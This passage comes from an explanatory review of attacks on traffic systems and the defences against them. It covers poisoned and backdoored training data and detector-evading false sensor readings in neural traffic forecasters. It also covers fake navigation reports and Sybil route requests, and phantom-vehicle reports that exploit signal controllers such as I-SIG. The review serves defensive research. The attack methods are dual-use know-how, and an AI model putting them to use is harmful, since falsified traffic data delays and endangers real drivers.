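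minimise | S(x) − y* |, where x differs from the true data by no more than δ

Here y* is the model the attacker wants the city to end up with. The method changes one data point at a time, retrains the model and checks whether it has moved closer to y*.

Traffic models must account for physical and legal limits, which complicates the attacker's calculation. For instance, a model that predicts queues at a traffic light has to include the shortest and longest green that the light allows. When a model reaches such a limit, its response to the data can have a sharp corner where the gradient doesn't exist. In the paper's small example, the attacker's gain is x + 2|x|, with the true data at x = 0. A step to the right gains 3 per unit and a step to the left gains 1. The usual gradient calculation fails at that corner, so the researchers measure the slope separately in each direction and choose the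 direction with the larger gain.

Their demonstration used a model that detects lane changes, and it assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the model and its training data. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data poisoning attacks on traffic state estimation and prediction*, had applied similar mathematics to traffic estimates and forecasts. The group says that false trips reported by phones can also corrupt training data.

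An outsider would have to plan the poisoning on a surrogate model. According to Zhang, *Transferability in data poisoning attacks on spatiotemporal traffic forecasting models* (Wang et al., 2025) found that poisoned data transfer between models with different architectures. Keeping a forecaster's design secret is therefore weak protection if the attacker can get at the data.

A backdoor is a form of poisoning that is hard to find by testing, because the model forecasts normally on clean data. In *BACKTIME* (2024), the attacker picks moments in the training data, inserts a small pattern called a trigger, and replaces the traffic that follows with a chosen sequence. When the trigger appears in live readings, the trained model predicts that sequence. In *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026), the false pattern comes some time after the trigger.

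*Beyond Immediate Activation* tests an attack that poisons 3 percent of the time points in a Californian traffic dataset, altering the data from 30 percent of the sensors at each of those points. That would be a lot of roadside equipment to tamper with. Someone with access to the stored data could poison it without visiting any sensors, but would still have to get the trigger into the live readings later.

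### Training a forecaster to resist attack

The usual defence against false live readings is adversarial training. Engineers attack the model while they train it, and adjust its weights until it forecasts well despite the attack. In symbols, where θ stands for the weights:

minimise over θ the maximum over X′ of L( f_θ(X′; A), Y )

The inner maximum is the attack described above. The outer minimum is training.

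Liu, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Robust Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting with Reinforced Dynamic Adversarial Training*, found that a model trained only against attacks on the best-connected sensors does poorly when other sensors are attacked. Attacking 80 percent of the sensors at once made training unstable. Attacking 10 percent worked better, provided the selection kept changing.

RDAT uses reinforcement learning to choose a damaging set of sensors to attack in each training round. The reward is based on how much more damage the attack does than one using a standard selection method. Raw forecast error would be a poor reward because it falls as the forecaster improves, even when the sensors are well chosen. Constantly changing the sensors can also weaken a model's resistance to earlier attacks, so RDAT trains each version partly to match the forecasts of the version before it.

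The researchers tested RDAT on PEMS-BAY with 20 percent of the sensors under attack, choosing those sensors in five different ways. The error was between 6.42 and 7.82 mph without a defence and between 2.02 and 2.09 mph with RDAT. On clean data, RDAT raised the error by only 0.02 mph. Ordinary adversarial training with randomly chosen sensors had already reduced the error under attack to about 2.2 mph, so most of the benefit came simply from attacking the model during training. *SAFER-predictor* (Liu, Jia and Rasouli, 2025) applies the technique to missing and noisy data, so it may be useful against ordinary faults too.

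These results are some evidence, but not strong evidence, that cities could largely solve the problem by changing how they train their forecasting models. The tests used the same kind of attack as the training, with the same limit on the size of each change, and the researchers measured success by the average over the whole network.

### A more realistic attacker

Zhang argues that earlier studies gave the attacker too many sensors and the wrong goal. The 2026 paper describes a different attacker, in five parts:

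- The attacker does not know the forecaster, and plans on a surrogate or by sending it a limited number of queries.
- The attacker can change the readings of only a few sensors.
- The attacker can see only some of the network and has to estimate the rest.
- The goal is local, such as making one route look slow, clearing a road or steering vehicles past a particular place.
- A false reading can take any value that the sensor could really produce, but it has to fit with the readings around it and with those just before it.

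The attacker can estimate the readings of unseen sensors by choosing the values that vary most smoothly along the road. If two sensors report 60 and 40 mph, the estimate for an unseen sensor halfway between them is 50 mph.

Having a realistic goal changes how one should measure an attack. Suppose false readings add 30 mph of error at 5 of PEMS-BAY's 325 sensors and none elsewhere. The network-wide error then rises by

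5 × 30 / 325 = 0.46 mph

An engineer who watches the average error would see it rise from about 2 mph with clean data to about 2.5 mph. Ordinary variation can be larger than this 0.5 mph increase. In the 2022 experiments by Liu and colleagues, the clean error was 1.27 mph for forecasts 15 minutes ahead and 1.89 mph for forecasts 45 minutes ahead. The target error, averaged over only the five attacked sensors, would rise from 2 to 32 mph.

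The "local" error in the 2022 paper measures how far the forecasts moved from their clean values, but it doesn't solve this problem because it still averages over every sensor in the network.

Zhang first tried a conventional attack, which limits the size of each change, on a connected stretch of five sensors. On PEMS-BAY, the target error of DCRNN, a recurrent forecaster, rose from 2.0 to 29.0 mph, while the errors of the other four forecasters ended between 5.5 and 8.2 mph. The network-wide error barely changed. Attacks planned on a surrogate model did less damage than those planned on the real model, but every pairing of surrogate and real model raised the error.

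Across about 400 variations of the attack, larger changes to the readings and a wider view of the network helped the attacker most. Knowledge of the model was less useful for choosing sensors. In three of four settings, picking the sensors with the most links on a public road map did more damage than using a surrogate model to find the sensitive ones. This agrees with the small benefit from careful selection found in 2022.

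### False readings that look like congestion

The main attack in Zhang's paper drops the limit on the size of each change. Instead it looks for readings that resemble the start of a real queue, by making the following total as small as possible:

(gap between the forecast and a chosen jam) + 0.02 × (total change) + 1.0 × (mismatch with neighbours) + 0.3 × (jerkiness)

The gap between the forecast and the jam covers only the target roads, and shrinking it lowers their forecast towards the jam. The penalty on the total change to the readings keeps the attacker from altering more than necessary.

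The mismatch is the difference between each reading and the average of its neighbours. One sensor at 20 mph among others at 60 would have a large mismatch, so the attack also lowers the readings at sensors one link away from the target stretch. The false slowdown then fades out along the road, as a real one might. The attacker therefore has to control more than the five target sensors, which is harder than the phrase "a few sensors" suggests.

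Jerkiness is |Z_t − 2Z_(t−1) + Z_(t−2)|, where Z_t is the reading at time t. It is zero for readings of 60, 55 and 50 mph, because the speed falls steadily, and 20 for readings of 60, 60 and 40 mph.

RDAT adversarial training did little against this attack. A model can learn to ignore readings that real traffic would never produce, but the false readings here are plausible, and a model that ignored them would also miss real queues. Zhang tested five forecasters on three datasets and found that RDAT made the target error worse than no defence in five of the 15 forecaster-dataset pairs.

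Zhang's description of RDAT as "nearly useless" here is a little too harsh. RDAT cut the target error by at least a fifth in four pairs, and by at least half in two of those, both with the STTN forecaster. But a city couldn't have known in advance that RDAT would help in its case.

### A detector for physically odd readings

Zhang's own defence, VetTraffic, is designed to identify suspect readings. It compares each sensor's reading with the value implied by its upstream neighbours and, separately, by its downstream neighbours. It also checks how abruptly the reading changes. A small neural network turns these results into a suspicion score between 0 and 1 for every sensor.

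VetTraffic keeps a suspicious reading and feeds the forecaster an adjusted version of it. It doesn't replace the reading with an estimate from neighbouring readings, because the attacker may have altered those too. A small add-on network computes the adjustment from the score, the neighbour estimate and the comparisons.

The underlying forecaster has already been adversarially trained on the congestion-shaped attack, and its weights stay fixed. The add-on makes no adjustment at first, so the combined system starts out identical to that forecaster. Zhang then trained the detector and the add-on against attacks designed with knowledge of both, and kept a new version only if it did better on attacked data held back for checking.

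The table gives the average error on the five target sensors under the congestion-shaped attack. "Trained on this attack" means the model had adversarial training on congestion-shaped readings, without the detector. The attacker has full knowledge of the model and the defence, which makes the test harsher than Zhang's threat model.

| Dataset and forecaster | No defence | RDAT | Trained on this attack | With detector |
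| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PEMS-BAY (mph): Graph WaveNet | 41.1 | 39.7 | 14.3 | 11.9 |
| PEMS-BAY: STGCN | 47.3 | 45.5 | 13.7 | 12.6 |
| PEMS-BAY: DCRNN | 56.5 | 48.7 | 17.2 | 15.0 |
| PEMS-BAY: STTN | 40.2 | 20.4 | 7.1 | 5.6 |
| PEMS-BAY: STAGGCN | 76.4 | 72.0 | 34.2 | 27.1 |
| METR-LA (mph): Graph WaveNet | 30.5 | 28.5 | 29.3 | 26.6 |
| METR-LA: STGCN | 29.7 | 33.0 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| METR-LA: DCRNN | 41.2 | 32.9 | 25.9 | 20.0 |
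| METR-LA: STTN | 29.3 | 30.7 | 20.9 | 21.8 |
| METR-LA: STAGGCN | 105.0 | 97.2 | 59.3 | 50.0 |
| PeMS-D4 (vehicles per 5 min): Graph WaveNet | 61.5 | 77.2 | 36.5 | 32.2 |
| PeMS-D4: STGCN | 64.8 | 65.9 | 26.6 | 19.9 |
| PeMS-D4: DCRNN | 102.5 | 74.7 | 26.2 | 24.2 |
| PeMS-D4: STTN | 36.9 | 13.6 | 17.5 | 17.2 |
| PeMS-D4: STAGGCN | 137.2 | 145.0 | 32.8 | 32.4 |

The detector outperformed adversarial training against the same attack in 13 of the 15 pairs, tied in one and did slightly worse in one. It lost almost no accuracy on clean data. The gains were mostly modest, from about 1 to 25 percent. Most of the protection on PEMS-BAY and PeMS-D4 came from training on the same attack.

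The forecasts were still poor with the detector in use. Their errors were 5.6 to 27.1 mph on PEMS-BAY, where the normal error is about 2 mph, and at least 20 mph on METR-LA.

Some of the forecast errors reported without a defense are larger than they could be in practice. A forecast can't be 105 mph too low on a road where traffic moves at 70 mph unless the model predicts a negative speed. A routing service that rejected impossible speeds would limit the error, but the forecast would then be a complete standstill, which might be just as useful to the attacker.

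### Wider attacks, adaptive attackers and known limits

An attacker may not use the exact attack that the engineers trained against. Zhang tested this by widening the attack to sensors two links from the target stretch, after training on attacks that reached only one link. The detector again did better in 13 of 15 pairs. In the best case, STGCN on PeMS-D4, it reduced the error from 32.3 to 21.7 vehicles per five minutes.

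Zhang concludes that detection generalises where adversarial training does not, and that its advantage grows as attacks differ more from those used in training. The evidence that the advantage grows is weak. With Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY, the detector's advantage rose from 2.7 mph at one link to 3.5 mph at three, but stayed at about 18 percent of the error. With STGCN on the same dataset, the advantage fell from 3.3 mph at two links to 2.0 mph at three, and the error with the detector had by then risen from 12.6 to 32.8 mph. The test also varies only the width of the attack, so it provides little evidence about attacks of a very different shape.

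An adaptive attacker can try to shift the forecast while keeping the suspicion score low. Against Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY, this raised the error with the detector from 11.9 to 13.6 mph. With adversarial training alone, the error was 14.2 mph, so the detector still helped, but the attack removed most of its advantage.

Zhang also checked whether the defence only looked strong because the attacker's search had got stuck, as has happened with many defences in other fields. The error kept rising as the attacker took more steps, from 5.1 at 10 steps to 23.8 at 80, so the search was working, which is good evidence that the test was fair. The rise also means that an attacker who takes more than the 40 steps used in the table can do more harm.

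The detector must not flag real congestion as an attack. It flagged between 62 and 100 percent of attacks and none of the slowest quarter of clean inputs. It can distinguish the two because a real slowdown matches the traffic upstream and downstream, while a false one strong enough to change the forecast doesn't quite match. Zhang accepts that an unusual real event could still look like an attack, and a low error rate in a benchmark can mean many false alarms across a city.

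Zhang acknowledges other limits. The detector helps little where sensor data are noisy, as in METR-LA. The add-on also gives an adaptive attacker something new to exploit, which is Zhang's explanation for the one pair that got worse. Training requires examples with the false readings labelled, and the tests don't cover attacks on the map of links between sensors. City streets would probably be harder still, because traffic lights create many more ordinary differences between neighbouring sensors' readings than occur on a freeway.

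### Five miles of freeway

In one example from PEMS-BAY, with Graph WaveNet as the forecaster, Zhang attacked a stretch of five sensors where traffic was moving at 68.1 mph. The false readings lowered the reported speed from 68.7 to 58.6 mph, which looks like the start of congestion.

At a steady speed, five miles takes 300 minutes divided by the speed in mph:

| Speed used | mph | Minutes for five miles | Extra minutes |
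| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True speed | 68.1 | 4.4 | none |
| False reading | 58.6 | 5.1 | 0.7 |
| Forecast, no defence | 31 | 9.7 | 5.3 |
| Forecast, trained on this attack | 53.9 | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| Forecast, with detector | 60.3 | 5.0 | 0.6 |

A false drop of 10 mph caused an error of 37 mph in the undefended forecaster's output and more than doubled the travel time. The paper reports a 26 percent increase in travel time, which matches the forecast of 53.9 mph from the model with adversarial training. With the detector, the increase was 13 percent.

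Even after adversarial training, the model forecast a speed lower than the false reading. Using the latest reading, 58.6 mph, as the forecast for the next hour would have been more accurate in this case. Only the system with the detector did better than this simple method. The detector's suspicion score for the stretch rose from 0 to 1 because the readings were well below the speeds expected from neighbouring sensors and changed more smoothly than real traffic does.

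Zhang considers the 26 percent increase enough to make a routing service send drivers another way. On this stretch the increase is 70 seconds, so it would divert drivers only if another route were nearly as fast. The undefended forecast would make a detour seem worthwhile even if it took five minutes longer.

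## How false travel times send real vehicles into congestion

A false forecast may delay one diverted driver by only a few minutes. It does more harm when thousands of drivers take the same detour, because each extra vehicle slows the others. Calculating the total delay requires a model of how drivers choose routes and how traffic slows as a road fills.

### User equilibrium and the travel-time formula

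Traffic engineers often assume that drivers settle into a user equilibrium, also called a Wardrop equilibrium, in which no driver can save time by switching routes. All the routes in use between two places take the same time, and any unused route would take at least as long. If one route were faster, drivers would move to it until it was no longer faster.

To estimate how long a road takes at a given level of traffic, many studies use a formula that the US Bureau of Public Roads published in 1964:

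t = f(1 + 0.15(n/c)^4)

Here t is the travel time, f is the travel time on an empty road, n is the number of vehicles per hour and c is the road's capacity. Because of the fourth power, traffic at half capacity adds only 1 percent to the travel time, while traffic at capacity adds 15 percent and traffic at one and a half times capacity adds 76 percent. Some studies replace the 0.15 and the 4 with other values.

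### A false delay on one of two routes

Suppose 3,000 vehicles an hour travel between two districts. Route A takes 10 minutes when empty and route B takes 12, and each has a capacity of 2,000 vehicles an hour. With honest data, about 2,164 vehicles take A:

10 × (1 + 0.15 × (2,164/2,000)^4) = 12.06 minutes

The other 836 take B, which is nearly empty and takes the same 12.06 minutes to within a second.

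Now an attacker makes the navigation app show a false 6-minute delay on A, and every driver believes it. Drivers leave A until B is as slow as A appears to be. About 557 vehicles stay on A, which appears to take 16.0 minutes but really takes 10.0. The other 2,443 are on B, which really does take 16.0 minutes. The average trip rises to 14.9 minutes, 2.84 minutes more than before:

2.84 × 3,000 / 60 = 142 extra vehicle-hours for every hour of the attack

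The size of the false delay limits the harm. Drivers will take route B only while it takes at most 6 minutes longer than A really does, if the app's data about B are unfalsified and up to date.

A smaller false delay would reduce these drivers' total travel time. User equilibrium doesn't minimize that total, because drivers ignore the delay they cause to others. Average travel time would be lowest, at 11.45 minutes, with 1,678 vehicles on A. A false delay of 1.6 minutes would produce that split and save 30 vehicle-hours every hour. Drivers as a group would lose time only if the false delay exceeded about 3.1 minutes.

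*On Poisoned Wardrop Equilibrium in Congestion Games* (Pan and Zhu, 2022) proposes the poisoned price of anarchy, a measure that takes this into account. It compares traffic under attack with the best possible arrangement under honest data. Measured as a ratio of total travel times, it is 1.30 in this example, and the ratio is 1.05 even without the attack.

### How many drivers follow the app

Many drivers don't use a navigation app or don't follow its suggestions. The table shows the 6-minute attack again, this time assuming that these drivers keep to their usual routes.

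| Share following the app | Vehicles on A | Minutes on A | Minutes on B | Average minutes | Change in vehicle-hours per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 2,164 | 12.06 | 12.06 | 12.06 | 0 |
| 25% | 1,623 | 10.65 | 12.40 | 11.46 | −30 |
| 50% | 1,082 | 10.13 | 13.52 | 12.30 | +12 |
| 75% | 557 | 10.01 | 16.01 | 14.90 | +142 |
| 100% | 557 | 10.01 | 16.01 | 14.90 | +142 |

When a quarter of drivers follow the app, the attack reduces the average travel time. It becomes harmful above about 46 percent, and the harm then grows quickly. Beyond about 74 percent, additional followers add no further harm, because B has become slow enough that some followers choose A despite the false delay.

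These thresholds depend on the example's numbers. If B were already nearly full, a much smaller group of followers could cause a jam.

### How long a false delay lasts

Vehicles that stay on A finish the trip in about 10 minutes, and their phones may report that time. If the app gives those reports enough weight, the false delay shrinks, more drivers return to A, and their phones send more accurate reports.

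The diversion also removes drivers from A whose data could contradict the false travel times. In the 25 and 50 percent rows of the table, everyone who follows the app has left A. The road still carries more than 1,000 vehicles an hour, but their drivers aren't following the app and may not be sending it data. The correction then has to come from loop detectors, phones that report their speed in the background, or users who ignore the app's advice.

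An attacker who keeps sending false reports can also outweigh a few honest ones. Under the rule that Wang and colleagues inferred for Waze, the false delay could last as long as fake vehicles outnumber real ones. The Haifa experiment suggests that it would continue for a while after the false reports stop.

Slow updates can prolong the congestion after the app has removed the false delay. *Realizing Wardrop Equilbria with Real-Time Traffic Information* (2009) describes a simulation of two equivalent routes in which travel times kept rising and falling without settling, because the displayed times were only as recent as the last car to finish each route.

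The same could happen on routes A and B. When the false delay disappears, the app shows 10 minutes for A and 16 for B. If all 3,000 drivers chose A before the next update, A would take 17.6 minutes while B stood empty.

### False guidance day after day

Commuters who lose time every morning may stop trusting their route-guidance app. In *Day-to-Day Traffic Network Modeling under Route-Guidance Misinformation*, Ka and Ukkusuri (2026) simulated 200 days of traffic with an attack from day 51 to day 100, mainly on the Sioux Falls network, a standard test case with 24 junctions and 76 road links.

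The attacker makes the app understate the travel time of every route that uses at least one of ten central links, which draws more vehicles into the main corridors. Drivers combine the app's figures with their own experience. A group of drivers begins to lose trust in the app when the gap between displayed and real travel times averages more than six minutes for that group.

| Understatement of travel time | Extra total travel time if trust stays fixed | Extra total travel time if trust can fall |
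| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 6.2% | 6.0% |
| 50% | 15.9% | 4.9% |
| 70% | 31.6% | 2.8% |
| 100% | 65.3% | 5.6% |

If drivers can lose trust in the app, the 30 percent understatement does more harm over the 50 days than any of the larger understatements in the table, because drivers don't notice it and keep following the app. The largest understatement raised actual travel time by 54 percent at its peak, before drivers stopped believing the app, but it is unrealistic because the app would have to show a travel time of zero.

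The simulation also included connected and automated vehicles, which rely on guidance more than other vehicles do. When the false reports understated travel times by 70 percent and trust stayed fixed, actual travel time rose by 29 percent with none of these vehicles in traffic and by 67 percent when they made up all of it. When trust could fall, the increases were 2.5 and 5.3 percent. For these vehicles, "trust" partly represents how reliable the link to the routing service seems, so for it to fall, some mechanism would have to make the vehicle stop using bad guidance.

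In the most extreme case, traffic returned to normal as soon as the attack ended, but drivers' trust took about 77 days to recover. If a real crash closed a road during that time, many drivers would ignore good advice. Ka and Ukkusuri chose plausible trust settings rather than measuring them on real drivers, so the six-minute threshold and the 77 days are illustrations.

### Lies sent directly to drivers

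An attacker can also bypass the navigation app and send false warnings to drivers. Waniek, Raman and colleagues (2021), in *Traffic networks are vulnerable to disinformation attacks*, showed 3,301 people a text message about an accident that asked them to use other routes. On a scale from 0 to 10, 89 percent rated their likelihood of complying at 6 or higher. Among 1,000 people asked about a "road ahead closed" sign, 97 percent gave a rating in that range. People may overstate their willingness to comply, so the researchers simulated a range of compliance rates.

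Their simulation covered a full day in Chicago, with more than five million trips on a network of about 235,000 one-way street segments. The attacker knew the road map but not the traffic, and warned drivers away from ten segments. The researchers proved that choosing the best targets is NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly on large networks. They instead used a simpler method, repeatedly picking the segment that lay on the largest number of shortest paths not already affected.

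With half of drivers complying, 9.3 percent of drivers had a longer trip and 7.3 percent had a shorter one. When the attacker picked segments at random, the shares were 5.5 and 5.6 percent. Some trips got faster because other drivers had left the road. Braess' paradox is another reason, since closing a road can speed up traffic by stopping drivers from crowding into the same few roads.

The number of trips that took at least an hour longer rose from about 1,100 when a quarter of drivers complied to about 29,300 when three quarters did. The higher figure is only around 0.6 percent of all trips. When all ten targets were in the central business district and three quarters of drivers complied, the effects reached as far as 2 km from the nearest target.

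In another simulation, a false advertisement for a sale drew drivers to a downtown store. If a tenth of the drivers who normally passed within 1 km went there, about 20,000 vehicles would change their trips. Traffic near the store became much heavier, but the vast majority of trips that stayed more than 1 km away had almost no delay.

Drivers in this simulation chose the shortest route by distance and never changed it to avoid a jam, which probably exaggerates the delays. The attack also lasted 24 hours without anyone exposing it. Waniek and colleagues suggest that navigation apps should let people near a reported incident confirm or deny it. Of the commonly used apps in 2021, only Waze did this, and it served about 11 percent of US users.

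### Fake requests for directions

If a navigation service recommended the shortest route to everyone, that route would jam, so the service may spread drivers over several routes based on how many people have asked for directions. An attacker can exploit this by sending fake requests, without reporting any false speeds.

*PRADA* (Yang, Lei and Zhu, 2024) models an attacker who wants more real drivers on one particular road, perhaps to bring customers past a restaurant. The attacker uses Sybil identities to request trips that would fill the alternative roads. The service predicts that those roads will be busy and sends real drivers down the target road.

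A test of this attack used a road network modeled on Sioux Falls with 40 real users, 20 for each of two trips. Normally 12 of them would use the target road, but the attacker raised this to 20 with fewer than 35 well-chosen fake requests. The same number of requests spread evenly or at random had less effect overall. The attack did not affect roads that were part of every available route, because the service had no alternative to offer.

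In this test the attacker needed nearly one fake request for every real user, which would mean thousands of requests on a busy corridor. Other attacks may need far fewer. Ka and Ukkusuri report that *On the Impact of Sybil-based Attacks on Mobile Crowdsensing for Transportation* (Söderhäll, Alimadadi and Papadimitratos, 2025) found that Sybil identities making up 3 percent of users could raise average travel time by about 20 percent.

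The attacker in *PRADA* also knows how the service calculates its recommendations, and the model covers only one round of recommendations. In practice, the fake travellers would never appear on the road, so a service that measured live speeds could discover that the alternative routes were clear.

Yang and colleagues tested two ways to reduce the attack's effect. In the first, each user has a 50% chance of receiving the new recommendation and otherwise keeps the old one. This halved the effect but also delays good recommendations.

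The second limits how far a recommendation can move from what the user normally receives:

Σ p_i × ln(p_i / q_i) ≤ T

Here q_i is the usual probability that the service recommends route i, p_i is the new probability, and T is the user's trust score. Suppose the service normally splits users equally between two routes. Changing the split to 60/40 gives a total of 0.02, and changing it to 90/10 gives 0.37. If T is 0.1, the service could make the first change but not the second.

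This limit reduced the attack's impact more than random updating did. It is based on the assumption that traffic usually changes gradually, so it would also block a large change that drivers needed after a real crash.

The paper also gives an example in which the attack shortens every driver's trip. Thirty drivers can take either of two outer routes or a shortcut that combines the busiest part of each. With ten drivers on each route, every trip takes 4 units of time, for a total of 120. Fake requests then make the shortcut look jammed, so 15 drivers take each outer route. Each trip takes 3.5 units, for a total of 105. Yang and colleagues call this the "Resilience Paradox" and say that they constructed the network to produce it.

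### A computer search for the worst attack

A badly chosen attack may do no harm, so *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Assessing False-Data Injection Attacks on Transportation Networks* (Eghtesad, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses reinforcement learning to search for the most damaging one on the Sioux Falls network. At each time step, the simulated attacker adds false delays to any roads it chooses, up to a fixed total. Vehicles then take whichever route looks fastest from the next junction.

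Training one program to set the false delay on every road would be difficult on a large network, so the researchers divided the map into four areas. One program divides the total false delay among the areas, and a separate program in each area divides that area's share among its roads. The programs receive a higher reward when more vehicles are still travelling, which teaches them to prolong trips.

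The trained attacker increased total travel time by 50 percent. A simpler attack added the most false delay to the roads that the most vehicles were about to use. This attack could reduce total travel time below its normal level by pushing some drivers off usually congested roads, much like the 1.6-minute false delay on route A.

In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing*, Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2026) model drivers who follow travel times less strictly. Each vehicle is more likely to take a road that looks fast, but sometimes takes another. The study also adds a detector, so the attacker must weigh a larger false delay against the risk of exposure.

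### How far the models overstate the damage

The 50 percent increase is best read as an estimate of the upper limit for that network and that total of false delay, because the attacker knows every vehicle's position and destination, can change the displayed time on any road at once, and all the drivers believe the displayed times. Someone with a set of fake phones would know and control much less.

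An attacker with less knowledge does much less harm. Ka and Ukkusuri found that attacking ten random links in Sioux Falls had no harmful effect, while attacking the ten most central links at the same strength raised travel time by 6.2 percent. An attacker can find central links on a public map, so keeping live traffic data secret would not prevent this smaller increase.

The attack's effect also depends on the size of the network. Ten links are 13 percent of the Sioux Falls network but only about 1 percent of the 914 links in a test network based on Anaheim, California. The same attack raised travel time in the Anaheim network by 2.9 percent with fixed trust and 1.6 percent when trust could fall. Travel times in that simulation vary by about 1.2 percent anyway, so the 1.6 percent increase is barely distinguishable from ordinary variation.

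Overestimating the attacker can lead to poor defences. Yu, Thorpe and colleagues (2024) argue in *Sensing Resource Allocation Against Data-Poisoning Attacks in Traffic Routing* that planning for the worst case makes routing too cautious. The travel-time formula helps to explain why. If a planner knows that route A carries 2,000 vehicles an hour, the expected delay is 1.5 minutes. If the true number is equally likely to be 1,000 or 3,000, the expected delay is 3.8 minutes, although the average is the same. A planner who is unsure about A may therefore send drivers elsewhere even if A is clear.

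Yu and colleagues suggest using a limited number of trusted observations, such as those from drones, to identify which kind of attack is under way. Their method requires the planner to list the possible attacks in advance.

Static models can also underestimate the damage, because the travel-time formula doesn't carry queues over from one hour to the next. In the two-route example, B receives 443 vehicles an hour more than its capacity, and the formula gives a delay of 4 minutes. If B can't carry more than 2,000 vehicles an hour and drivers can't see the queue, the last vehicle to arrive in the first hour waits 13 minutes, and the last in the second hour waits 27. With live data about B, drivers would start to return to A once the wait on B reached about 4 minutes, and the formula's estimate would be roughly right.

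None of these figures comes from an attack on real traffic. A field experiment would have to mislead thousands of drivers without their knowledge, which Waniek and colleagues considered an ethical and safety problem. A single trial would also provide too little data to separate the attack's effect from ordinary variation.

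## How false vehicle reports change traffic signals

False data can delay even drivers who ignore navigation apps, because a signal controller that relies on vehicle-to-infrastructure (V2I) reports may keep a light green for vehicles that don't exist.

In simulations, the added delay ranged from about 5 percent to more than 400 percent. It depended heavily on how the controller plans and which reports the attacker could change, but surprisingly little on how much the attacker knew about the controller.

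### One phantom car and the I-SIG system

The US Department of Transportation sponsored an early signal system of this kind, the Intelligent Traffic Signal System (I-SIG), which reduced total delay by 26.6 percent in tests at real junctions in Arizona and California. In 2018, *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, by Chen, Yin and colleagues, showed that false reports from one car could cancel out a reduction of that size.

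The attacker's car might be standing at a gas station beside the junction. It uses a genuine radio and signs its messages with a valid digital certificate, but it sends a false position and speed. Properly checked signatures would have stopped the fake Dutch cyclists, but they don't stop this attack. A certificate proves who sent a message but not that its contents are true, as Huang, Wong and colleagues (2020) point out in an early version of *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks*.

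I-SIG uses each report to estimate when the vehicle will reach the stop line. It then counts how many vehicles will arrive each second on each of eight movements, and searches for the signal plan with the least total delay. There are typically more than 100 vehicles near the junction, so one extra car should make almost no difference.

False reports made a large difference because I-SIG planned only two stages ahead. A stage covers all the movements of one street, including its left turns, so a two-stage plan gives each movement exactly one green light. The software first selected the plans that left the fewest vehicles unserved, then compared their total delay.

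Suppose the queue on the main street will clear in 12 seconds while 20 cars wait on the side street. An attacker falsely reports that another car will arrive on the main street in 30 seconds. The signal plan has only one green for the main street, so that green must last until this phantom car has passed. Each of the 20 cars waits 18 seconds longer, for a total of 360 seconds. A plan with a second green for the main street could switch after 12 seconds and leave the phantom car for the second green.

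The car with the latest arrival time decides when the green ends, which Chen and colleagues call the "last vehicle advantage". They tried every possible false report on each of 873 snapshots of simulated traffic. The most damaging report for each snapshot raised total delay by an average of 68.1 percent.

When I-SIG planned five stages ahead, the increase fell to 11.5 percent. The developers had chosen two stages because the roadside computers were slow. A plan has to be ready within the shortest permitted green, usually five to seven seconds, and planning three stages took more than three seconds, not counting other work. Planning only two stages seemed to do little harm, since it caused just 6.5 percent more delay than planning five when vehicle reports were accurate.

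### Is an attacked I-SIG worse than no I-SIG?

The paper says that the attack makes traffic 23.4 percent worse than it would be without the system. That figure appears to come from multiplying two others:

(1 − 0.266) × (1 + 0.681) = 1.234

The 26.6 percent saving and the 68.1 percent increase come from separate tests at different junctions with different traffic, and nobody ran the attacked system and the old signals side by side. The result also depends heavily on which figure is used for the saving. Later work by some of the same researchers cites a maximum saving of 16.33 percent from I-SIG's original study, which would make the attacked system 41 percent worse than having no system. It is fairly safe to say that the attack cancelled the benefit, but the 23.4 percent is only a rough estimate.

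The 68.1 percent figure is better supported. The snapshot tests estimated delay with I-SIG's own formula, so Chen and colleagues also ran hour-long simulations of a real junction, using traffic they had filmed and counted there. The simulated attacker had a few seconds and an ordinary laptop to choose each false report. Total delay rose by 66.7 percent, or about 19 vehicle-hours for every hour of the attack.

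### When only some cars send reports

Those results assume that every vehicle sends reports. Until at least 95 percent do, I-SIG estimates where the others are. It finds the stopped car farthest from the junction in each lane and assumes that a queue fills the space in front of it, with one vehicle every 6.56 metres. A single false report of a car stopped 300 metres back can therefore add a queue of about 45 vehicles.

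The table shows how much total delay increased in the hour-long simulations. The attacker used the last vehicle advantage against two-stage planning, and false queues against five-stage planning in simulations where some vehicles sent no reports.

| Share of vehicles sending reports | Two-stage planning | Five-stage planning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 66.7% | 4.8% |
| 75% | 61.7% | 181.6% |
| 50% | 64.2% | 193.3% |
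| 25% | 46.2% | 133.2% |

Planning further ahead nearly removed the problem when every vehicle sent reports, but made it much worse when some didn't. A five-stage plan can delay some vehicles, and the attacker can then delay them again at the next planning step. In the snapshot tests, which measured one attack at a time, false queues added only about 34 percent.

In every simulation with false queues, the postponed vehicles eventually filled the left-turn lanes on at least one approach and blocked the lanes beside them. In one simulation, the blockage began after about 19 minutes. From then on, roughly half the vehicles on the blocked approach needed nearly three minutes for a trip that normally took half a minute, and 22 percent needed more than seven minutes.

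The Department of Transportation had estimated that it would take 25 to 30 years for 95 percent of vehicles to carry the radios, even if the law required them in new cars. A system of this kind would therefore be at its most vulnerable for decades.

### Learning the timing rule by listening

Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker could run I-SIG's software, which was open source. An outsider attacking a commercial controller would have to work out its control rule from its behaviour. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks*, tested whether that was possible.

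Vehicles broadcast their positions by radio and the junction broadcasts the state of its lights, which gives the attacker all the information they need. The researchers recorded 30 simulated hours of these broadcasts, covering 2,206 signal plans, and used most of the data to train a surrogate model made of two decision trees. A decision tree predicts a number through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than nine cars are waiting.

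The surrogate needed only the number of approaching vehicles and their estimated arrival times. It predicted the length of the first green in a stage to within about half a second on average. It had learned the rule well enough that total delay rose by just 1.5 percent when the researchers used it in place of I-SIG to control the lights.

The attacker then looked for false reports that would change the predicted plan as much as possible. Reporting one phantom car at a time raised total delay by 19 percent. Reporting several at once raised it by only 23 percent, because adding cars to the count lengthens a green light only slightly, while one late arrival can extend it to the maximum.

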